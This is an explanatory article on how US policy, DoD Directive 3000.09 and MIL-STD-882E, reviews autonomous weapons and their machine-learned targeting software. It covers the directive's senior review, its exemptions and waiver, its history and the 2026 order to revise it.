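# DoD Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E: How the United States Reviews Autonomous Weapons and Their Software

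## The two tracks of review for a US autonomous weapon

Under US military policy, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no further action by an operator. Two Pentagon documents bear most directly on whether such a weapon and its software are fit for use. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a few senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding (operational use). MIL-STD-882E, the department's *System Safety* (2012), is its standard practice for finding and reducing the ways its equipment could cause accidental harm. It covers every kind of defence system, and for software it bases the amount of analysis and testing on how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has.

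The standard dates from May 2012, and Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive's present text took effect in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, but the 2023 text is the latest known. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In September 2025 an executive order gave the department the secondary title Department of War, so newer papers use "Secretary of War" where the directive and the standard use the older name.

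### Selecting and engaging a target

Engaging a target means using force against it, lethal or not. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects to engage. Under the directive, a weapon can by itself search an area, detect and track potential targets, and rank them by priority, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides which target or specific group of targets to engage. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target, even though the missile steers itself.

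The Phalanx gun is an old example of a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends a warship against missiles that have got past its other defences, and it was first installed on a ship, the USS Coral Sea, in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment (checking whether the target is destroyed), and it fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft. But its original task was narrow. Few harmless things fly at a warship as fast as an anti-ship missile, and engineers can specify in advance which speeds and courses make a radar track a threat.

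Identifying targets is harder for a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that flies over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. Over land, the possible targets are vehicles, guns and people mixed in with other vehicles and people, and speed and heading do little to tell them apart. Designers can instead give the munition a camera and an image classifier, a program that assigns each object in the picture to a category such as tank or truck. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage a target without an operator.

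American weapons of this kind keep a person closer to the decision, at least according to public accounts. The U.S. Marine Corps describes a new loitering munition with target-locking that Marines guide to its target. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports that Army researchers want to put target recognition on small drones so that squads detect targets faster. Altius drones, made by the US defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets on their own, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly operates what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

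It is unclear how long that restraint will last. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story from June 2026, a Pentagon official says the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The story also describes new targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, which states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

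### What a learned function is

The classifier in such a munition is a learned function, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Developers collect a large number of pictures, label each with the right answer, and feed them to a program with adjustable numbers called parameters. The program assigns a label to each picture, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats until the program does well enough on pictures that the developers held back from training. No line of the finished program defines what a tank looks like. What the program has learned depends on the pictures, and if every tank in the training data stood on sand, it may have learned to treat sand as a sign of a tank.

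In use, a classifier typically computes a raw score for each of its categories and converts these into confidence scores. A common formula is p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where z_i is the raw score for category i and the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose a classifier's only categories are tanks, trucks and buses, and an object gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The confidence scores are about 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. If the designers set the threshold for a match at 90 percent, the weapon will treat the object as a tank.

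Under this formula, the scores for the known categories always add up to 100 percent. Given an image of a combine harvester, the classifier will still divide the full 100 percent among tank, truck and bus, and the score for tank can be high. Designers can add a category for "anything else", but they have to supply examples for it, and a battlefield will contain things those examples don't cover. A confidence of 93.6 percent therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 93.6 percent of the time, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

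### Whom each document binds

The Pentagon's leadership uses directives to set policy and assign duties to particular offices. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (which run operations), the defence agencies and every other organisation within the department. It does not apply to companies. If a firm develops an autonomous drone with its own money, the directive's duties fall on the part of the department that wants to develop, buy or use the drone, and they affect the firm only through that customer's requirements.

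A military standard is a technical document that sets out a common way of doing something, so that buyers and suppliers don't have to work it out again for each purchase. It binds a contractor only when a contract requires it, and only as far as the contract provides. Under MIL-STD-882E, if a contract requires the standard but names no specific task, only the definitions and general requirements in Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory. Most of the rest consists of numbered tasks for management, analysis, evaluation and verification. The government must order each task by number, because ordering one does not include any other. For example, a program office (the government team that runs an acquisition) that wants a functional hazard analysis must put Task 208 in the contract.

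The software rules are in Section 4, so simply citing the standard imposes them. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, describes the mandatory sections the same way and dates the latest amendment, Change 1, to 27 September 2023.

### System safety

The standard sets out the discipline of system safety. Its two basic terms are hazard, a condition that could lead to unintended harm, and mishap, the event in which the harm occurs. For a loitering munition, one hazard might be a classifier that mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, and the mishap would be the resulting deaths. Engineers first look for hazards across the system's whole life, from design to disposal, and rate each by the severity and probability of the possible mishap. They then try to reduce the risk, using methods that the standard ranks. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by design changes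 that make the mishap less severe or less likely, devices that interrupt it, and warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and program staff should avoid relying on them alone when the mishap could be catastrophic or critical, the two worst of the four severity categories.

Some risk usually remains, and an official with the proper authority must accept it before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard. The standard defines "acceptable risk" as the risk this official is willing to accept without further mitigation, and it sets no fixed numerical ceiling. If a hazard proves worse after fielding than the engineers thought, an official with the proper authority must accept the revised risk.

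Estimating the probability of failure, one step in this process, does not work for software. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the records of similar valves, but most software is specific to its application, and MIL-STD-882E describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware, and a table sets the amount of work required for each combination of severity and control.

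### Where the directive calls on the standard

The two tracks are formally connected because the directive twice requires system safety in accordance with Military Standard 882E. Its statement of policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have appropriate system safety, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity, in line with the standard and the department's cybersecurity instruction. What counts as appropriate depends on the potential consequences of outside interference or an unintended engagement. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The directive's list of duties also requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to develop and implement "software system safety in accordance with Military Standard 882E". The directive cites the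 May 2012 edition of the standard.

These duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, so the safety track covers some weapons that need no senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon needs senior review only if it also has a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. The duties also explain how a document that binds only the department can govern a contractor's software. The directive makes the military service responsible for system safety, and the service can pass that obligation to the contractor by writing the standard into the contract.

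The connection is looser when officials decide whether to approve a weapon. The directive lists what senior officials must verify before each of the two approvals. Both lists include system safety, but neither mentions MIL-STD-882E. Before development, the system safety criterion refers only to the cybersecurity instruction. Before fielding, it also refers to an instruction on protecting technology and programs and a manual on how the department sets military requirements. This may be loose drafting, since the general duties still apply and it is hard to see how anyone would judge a weapon's system safety without the records that work under the standard produces. Still, the criteria do not expressly require reviewers to check how the targeting software was rated under the standard, or whether the contractor finished the work that the rating called for. The standard does not mention the directive,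 because its 2012 text came out six months before the directive's first version.

### The question for a learned targeting function

Approval by senior officials depends mainly on autonomy, meaning whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. The rigor of the software work depends on hazard and control. Neither depends on whether engineers wrote the targeting function or trained it. The question is whether the two tracks together still cover a trained targeting function.

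A munition that picks its own targets and could kill the wrong people should arguably trigger review under both DoD Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E, whatever technology it uses. According to AcqNotes' summary, hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons belong in the system safety process like any others. The directive also has specific provisions for weapons with AI, including tests of whether the AI is robust.

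The safety work that MIL-STD-882E requires may not reveal enough about software that uses machine learning. For the most critical software, the standard calls for analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. But a classifier's code contains only arithmetic. What it classifies as a tank depends on parameters learned from training data, and reading those one by one explains very little. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, said as a personal view that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. Slides from a 2024 NDIA event show a joint working group of the services assigned to review and update the standard.

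If an operator must consent to each attack, as Anduril's chief executive described for the Altius, the weapon is semi-autonomous and can skip the senior review. This applies even though a classifier may have proposed the target and the operator may have only seconds and a small picture to judge it by. The safety track then has to deal with the classifier without the senior review.

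## How the directive's senior review works

The senior review applies to a fairly small group of the weapons that the directive covers. The Department of Defense's 2023 text governs the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, whether they use kinetic force, such as a bullet or a blast, or non-kinetic force, such as jamming a radar.

### What the directive leaves out

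The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. It gives no reasons for these exclusions. The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters for learned targeting functions, because an unarmed surveillance drone might carry the same classifier as a loitering munition and send an artillery battery the positions of objects it labels as tanks. The directive covers the munition but not the drone, even though a wrong label from either could kill the same people.

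The directive also does not cover other parts of the government. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, even though the agency has taken part in armed drone operations.

Early research needs no senior approval either. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023, calls it a myth that the directive regulates research, prototyping or experiments. He is right about the senior review, but the directive's scope includes design and testing, so its general duties on safety and human judgment arguably begin before that review.

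### Two approvals, three signatures each

The first review comes before formal development. Formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that starts full engineering work, for the largest programs. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review, once the program has finished maturing the technology. Engineers may well have trained early versions of a classifier by then. The second review comes before fielding. A prototype that troops take to war counts as fielded, regardless of how the department acquired it.

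The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, at the second. A weapon that the department both develops and fields needs both reviews, which implies that one it buys ready-made needs only the second.

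The military service or agency that wants the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text (Scharre, 2023), notes that the 2012 version did not specify where to start. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted that version.

### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

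1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number (the directive calls them "time-critical or saturation attacks"). They must be defending an installation with people in it or a platform with people on board, and they may engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
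3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

Phalanx belongs to the second group, and Horowitz uses it as his example of a weapon that needs no senior review. The directive's flow chart presents the exemptions as a series of yes-or-no questions, the first of which also covers whether an earlier approval already applies to the weapon. If any answer is yes, the program returns to the ordinary acquisition rules. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials. If they don't approve it, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it.

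The third exemption is looser than the second because, as Scharre observes, it lacks the condition about local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies through enemy territory and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them without anyone having sought senior approval, since tanks are materiel even though they have crews inside. The exemption requires operator supervision, so the design must let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. But this is a design requirement, and a ground robot far behind enemy lines may still lose its radio link.

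Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on testing, system safety and legal review. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also ensure that acquisition guidance requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as a box to check, which the 2012 process lacked. The addition is useful, but the directive does not require anyone outside the program to confirm its reasons. Once a weapon is in service, combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies it beyond the exemption's limits without senior approval.

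### What a program has to show

Section 3 of the directive sets testing rules for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Programs must verify and validate hardware and software, which roughly means checking that engineers built what the requirements describe and that the result does its job. They must also test the weapon under realistic conditions and analyse unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must show that its algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed on new data and that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the rigour of the robustness test depends on those requirements.

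After initial operational testing, later changes need tests to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The system also needs further tests when it gains a new "operating state", which the glossary defines as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that changes the operating state and so requires new tests. That reading is sensible, but it depends on how the program defines its states. For a loitering munition, the states might be searching, tracking and diving, and retraining the classifier could change what the munition dives at without changing any of those states.

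Section 4 lists what the senior officials must verify but mostly does not specify what evidence they should see. The right-hand columns below list possible evidence for each item, for a loitering munition with an image classifier.

**Before formal development**

| The officials must verify that | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment in the way they plan to use the weapon | A description of who decides to launch, what that person knows by then, and what anyone can still stop afterwards |
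| The weapon will complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, or else stop or ask an operator | Specifications for maximum flight time and search area, and for what the munition does when it reaches either limit |
| The design and the planned use account for risks to non-targets | An analysis of what the classifier could confuse with a target in the places where the munition will fly |
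| The design, including system safety, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity, minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Hazard analyses and software ratings under MIL-STD-882E, and a cybersecurity assessment |
| Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action | A test plan with camouflage, decoys and jamming, and with pass marks that the program fixes in advance |
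| Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | A plan for recording where the training data came from and who is responsible for the classifier |
| Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | The written opinion |

**Before fielding**

| The officials must verify that | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon lawfully | Results of exercises with trained crews, including some in which the right decision is not to launch |
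| Safety and security measures are in place, and a monitoring regime will catch changes in environment, data inputs and use | Hazard records with a signature for each remaining risk, and a plan for collecting and checking images from the field |
| Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that the program can correct unintended behaviour quickly | Error rates by type of object, terrain and weather, and a timed trial of retraining, retesting and reloading the classifier |
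| Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do | Manuals that describe where the classifier fails, and training records |
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and activate and deactivate its functions | Trials with ordinary operators under time pressure |
| Use of the AI will be consistent with the ethical principles and strategy | A record of how the program met each commitment in its earlier plan |
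| Lawyers have completed the legal review | The final opinion, covering the version that troops will receive |

None of these items contains a number. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not getting the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be, but the criteria themselves leave the answer to the reviewers.

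The first review is also weaker for a learned function than for ordinary software. If engineers write the rules for selecting targets, reviewers can read the planned rules before development starts. A classifier's behaviour isn't settled until training ends, so at the first review officials can examine the data and test plans, and perhaps an early version, but not the function troops will use. They therefore have to rely mostly on the second review, when the department has already spent much of the money.

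### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An approval covers the weapon that the officials reviewed. A modified version must go through both stages of review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the approval no longer covers it. A weapon that gains its first autonomous mode also needs the review, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch thinks the rule could address an old complaint about drones, that the military armed them without proper review because it had first deployed them unarmed for surveillance.

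It is unclear how this applies to a retrained classifier, because the directive does not define "substantially". Retraining changes the parameters and can change which objects the munition attacks, but program managers may see it as routine maintenance of the same algorithm. The answer therefore depends largely on what the officials approved. If the approval names a particular version of the classifier and its training data, a new version falls outside it, but an approval for "image-based recognition of armoured vehicles" could cover years of retraining.

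A similar problem arises when an unchanged weapon is used in a new environment. The rule refers to modified versions and variants, so it may not apply to an unaltered munition that a commander moves from desert to farmland, where the classifier has more objects to misidentify. The requirement to monitor changes in environment and data inputs seems more likely to cover this case. But monitoring leads to more testing, and the directive does not state when the weapon should return to the senior officials for review.

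### The waiver and the working group

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent military need, set an expiry date for a waiver, or require a review once the emergency is over. The flow chart doesn't show the waiver.

The waiver covers only Section 4 and the paragraph that requires the approvals, so the duties on testing and system safety remain, and each service must still have lawyers review the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

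Section 5 of the directive sets up the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the senior officials who make the decision. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its other members come from the offices of the two other under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the group would "put the paper package together" for the senior officials, according to Breaking Defense.

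Services can also ask the group whether a weapon needs the review and what problems it might meet there. They must request this advice, so a program office that is confident its weapon is semi-autonomous can document that view and proceed without it. The group has members who cover testing, AI and law, but none from a system safety office, so no member is there specifically to check the software work under MIL-STD-882E.

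### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense amended the first version in May 2017, but only to update titles and references, so the 2023 text is the first real revision. It kept the two reviews and the standard of human judgment, but its details changed a good deal more than Horowitz's description of it as "not a major policy change" suggests.

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, the same three officials signed at both stages: the under secretary for policy; the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The department split the acquisition post in two in 2018, and under the new directive each successor signs at a different stage. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs now signs instead of the chairman.

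The 2012 version had three exemptions from the review. It exempted a supervised autonomous weapon only if the weapon was defending a crewed base or was on board a crewed platform. Scharre explains that this kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that condition. It allows networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base or ship it protects, and it adds the exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense points out the danger if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. The weapon could then fire in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003, though it could also save lives during a missile attack.

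The old exemption for supervised defence excluded "selecting humans as targets". The new one covers only materiel targets, which Scharre considers the same in substance. Neither version of the directive prohibits autonomous weapons that attack people, but such weapons need the senior review. Horowitz suggests they would find it harder to pass, because it is easier to show that an algorithm can recognise ships or planes than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

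The 2023 directive dropped a safeguard from the 2012 version, which required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The rule may have seemed redundant, because a drone meant to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and needs the review anyway. But the need for review depends on what the drone's makers intend, and the old rule applied regardless of their intent.

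The 2023 text is stricter in other places. The 2012 version limited engagements in time, and the new one adds limits on area and other conditions. Scharre concludes that the department can't field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography. The new text also adds a requirement to account for risks to non-targets and a definition of "specific target group". Under that definition, an operator selects a target group by picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by telling a munition to attack any tank of a certain model. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document because it settles how much a weapon can do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

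The provisions on AI are all new, since the 2012 text does not mention AI. Besides the ethical principles, the robustness tests and the monitoring of data inputs, the directive now calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre links this last provision to deep learning, the method behind most modern image classifiers. Use of deep learning began to grow quickly in 2012, and it often produces systems whose workings are hard to explain.

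The 2012 version of the directive did not name MIL-STD-882E. It required appropriate "safeties" and cited only a directive on information security. The formal link between the directive and the standard therefore dates from January 2023.

The 2023 directive made the waiver easier to obtain. As Scharre reads the 2012 text, the three signatories had to request a waiver together. That text also expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version lets any one official make the request and drops the exclusion. Lawyers must still review the weapon because the services have a separate duty to do so, but a waiver can now remove the legal review from the directive's approval process.

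### Why human judgment doesn't mean a human in the loop

Both versions require designs that let the people commanding and operating a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. Many people have read this as requiring a human in the loop, which usually means that a person selects each target. (A person on the loop can watch and intervene, and a person out of the loop can do neither.) In Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic wrote that the first directive required a human in the loop for lethal force. Horowitz reports that senior defence leaders sometimes make the same claim.

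The directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone who is accountable for it. The Congressional Research Service describes this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose, and he argues that it suggests a kind of constant supervision that even ordinary guided missiles don't get.

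Horowitz gives the example of a ship's Phalanx gun, which its operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming at the ship. He counts that decision as the human judgment. A future air-to-air missile might use a vision algorithm to find its target after launch, when no one could call it back. He thinks such a missile can still meet the requirement for human judgment, because a commander has authorised the force and a pilot has decided to fire. He considers an autonomous tank much harder because it would meet so many different objects and situations, and he expects it to need far more human oversight.

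This account is coherent, but it moves the human decision to an earlier point, when the person knows less about what the weapon will meet. The quality of the decision depends on how well that person can predict what the weapon will do. A commander who doesn't know that a weapon's classifier mistakes combine harvesters for tanks can't exercise much judgment about sending the weapon over farmland at harvest time. The criteria on training and doctrine are meant to help with this, but for a learned function, training and doctrine can cover only what the tests happened to reveal. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive never explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. In effect, the signatories decide for weapons that need the senior review, while the decision for exempt weapons is left to the ordinary acquisition process.

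Nuclear weapons are an exception. Horowitz cites the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

### The loophole criticism

Human Rights Watch calls the waiver one of several "significant loopholes" that the new directive kept from the old one. It also objects that officials won't discuss whether particular weapons have gone through the review. It is milder about the exemptions, and concedes that the one for defence against sudden or massed attacks may be legitimate. Its larger complaint is that the directive prohibits nothing, so even a weapon that targets people without meaningful human control can go ahead with three signatures or a waiver.

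Some of its objections concern wording. In the 2012 text, testing would "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while in the 2023 text it would provide only "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer. It is also more realistic for a learned function, since no finite set of tests can establish how a classifier will treat every object it encounters. However, the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

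In both versions of the directive, the definition of an unintended engagement ends by including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch leaves out that ending when it quotes the new definition, which weakens its worry that the definition covers force against the wrong target but not unintended harm to civilians nearby.

The drafters reply that the directive was never meant as a ban. Horowitz said at its release that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, and he has since argued that the mistaken belief in a ban holds back useful systems. He describes the review as an extra look at weapons that might raise concerns, using criteria that any weapon should meet. Critics largely agree that the directive is not a ban. Mary Wareham, a founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that it is "not a policy of self-restraint".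 Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to signal to program managers that they could proceed, by telling them what requirements they would have to meet.

So the dispute over prohibition is about what US policy should be, and the directive's text can't resolve it. But a review procedure can have gaps even if nobody intended it as a ban, and Horowitz's reply to that concern is less complete. Horowitz defends the exemptions for defensive systems by arguing that existing processes already ensure their safety. That argument is good for Phalanx, which has a narrow task and decades of service. It is much weaker for an armed ground robot with a newly trained classifier, which could qualify for the third exemption without any such record.

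## The senior review in use and the 2026 order to revise it

The criteria for the senior review are public, but outsiders have almost no way to tell how officials apply them. As of early December 2026, no known public account names a weapon that passed the review, failed it or received a waiver.

### The record since 2012

Nobody seems to have used the review for most of the directive's first decade. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. He still thought the policy had succeeded so far, because it had established a strong commitment to human judgment.

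The word "required" is ambiguous. As Breaking Defense noted, either no program had the features that trigger the review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any program that did. Horowitz's later wording slightly favours the first reading, since a program that needed a waiver would arguably have triggered the process.

A count of zero also has innocent explanations. The review begins only at formal development, and in early 2023 the most advanced US programs were still experiments. Breaking Defense cites the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone program, and the Navy's uncrewed ships Sea Hunter and Overlord. Older defensive weapons such as Phalanx were exempt. So the review may have worked as its drafters intended. But if the statements are accurate, the department had no experience applying its own test when the 2023 text took effect, and no past decisions to show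 what an "appropriate" level of human judgment was.

Officials' answers about the review's use became vaguer in 2023. On 30 January, five days after the new text took effect, Pentagon officials briefed groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham reported that the groups asked about past use of the review and the officials said they couldn't comment on specific weapons. Horowitz gave reporters the same answer that summer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* also quotes an unnamed senior department expert on autonomy, who said in August that the department had "started that process" under the new text. He wasn't sure how much he could discuss because it was "not unclassified".

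In September a spokesperson again declined to discuss any particular weapon. DefenseScoop then asked whether any autonomous weapon had been through an assessment, and whether refusing to say was official policy. The spokesperson had nothing to add about systems "that have gone through or are currently going through" the review. The reply seems to be a refusal to confirm anything, although its wording could imply that such systems exist.

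The officials did not explain their silence. One possible reason is that confirming a certain drone needed the review would reveal to an adversary that the drone has an autonomous mode. That is a decent argument for not naming weapons, but a weaker one for withholding the total, which the department disclosed in 2019, when it was zero.

The best public evidence that any weapon has entered the review is still one anonymous remark from August 2023. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. As of July, Just Security had found no reports that the military had authorised fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct statement from the department that it hadn't. It mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as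 one that could eventually produce such a weapon.

### What the department must report to Congress

Congress has imposed three reporting duties on the department, each through a different year's National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets defence policy. The Congressional Research Service lists them as follows.

| Provision | What the department must report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal year 2024 act (Public Law 118-31) | Any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
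| Section 1066, fiscal year 2025 act (Public Law 118-159) | A "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment" of lethal autonomous weapon systems | Every year through 31 December 2029 |
| Section 1061, fiscal year 2026 act (Public Law 119-60) | Any waiver issued under the directive | The primer gives no deadline |

Under the third duty, the department can no longer waive the review for a weapon without notifying Congress, which should prevent a repeat of the puzzle over the 2019 statement, at least for lawmakers. The public may learn nothing from these provisions. The first two reports go to the defence committees, and the Congressional Research Service cites no published report under any of the three provisions, though it is unclear whether one exists.

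The annual report may also cover fewer weapons than it appears to. The primer uses "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons with a human out of the loop, as distinct from operator-supervised weapons, which the directive also counts as autonomous. If the department reads the law as the primer does, it could leave supervised weapons out of the report. Under either reading, the report would omit a semi-autonomous munition whose classifier proposes targets to an operator.

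### The pressure for change in 2026

The order to rewrite the directive came after the Pentagon had pushed for several months to use AI faster. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum encouraging the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts. An order that month called for vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. That order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

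One vendor, Anthropic, which supplies AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was not over the directive, but it drew attention to how much the directive permits, since it does not contain the kind of prohibition the company wanted.

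According to the Bloomberg story that NDTV carried, the targeting doctrine that the military approved in April also predicts a move from current "human in the loop" practice, in which a person initiates each action, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on those dilemmas but doesn't supply them.

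A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions "significant" and said they came from a process that had taken several years. The Pentagon said separately that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter because it describes the present, while the chapter is about the future. Its meaning also depends on which decisions count as critical.

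Doctrine can't exempt a weapon from the directive, and more weapons would probably need the senior review in the future that doctrine describes. If AI initiates an attack while a person only monitors it, the weapon is what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it needs the three signatures unless an exemption applies. A military that wants many such weapons for offensive use therefore has a reason to want a quicker review.

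### What Memorandum 11 orders

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders the revision in a single sentence. It requires the secretary to "issue an update to DOD Directive 3000.09 on Autonomy in Weapon Systems" within 90 days, which made the deadline 3 September. The directive must then be reviewed annually to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The stated aim is "to ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems", on condition that they "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The last clause requires either those systems or the directive itself (the grammar is unclear) to "remain consistent with the policy set forth in section 2 of this memorandum".

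The memorandum doesn't mention the senior review, its signatories or its exemptions, so the department could comply by making minor edits or by removing one of the two approvals. The update has to match the policy in Section 2, which supports either course. Section 2 directs agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official who found the senior review slow could cite. But it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested.

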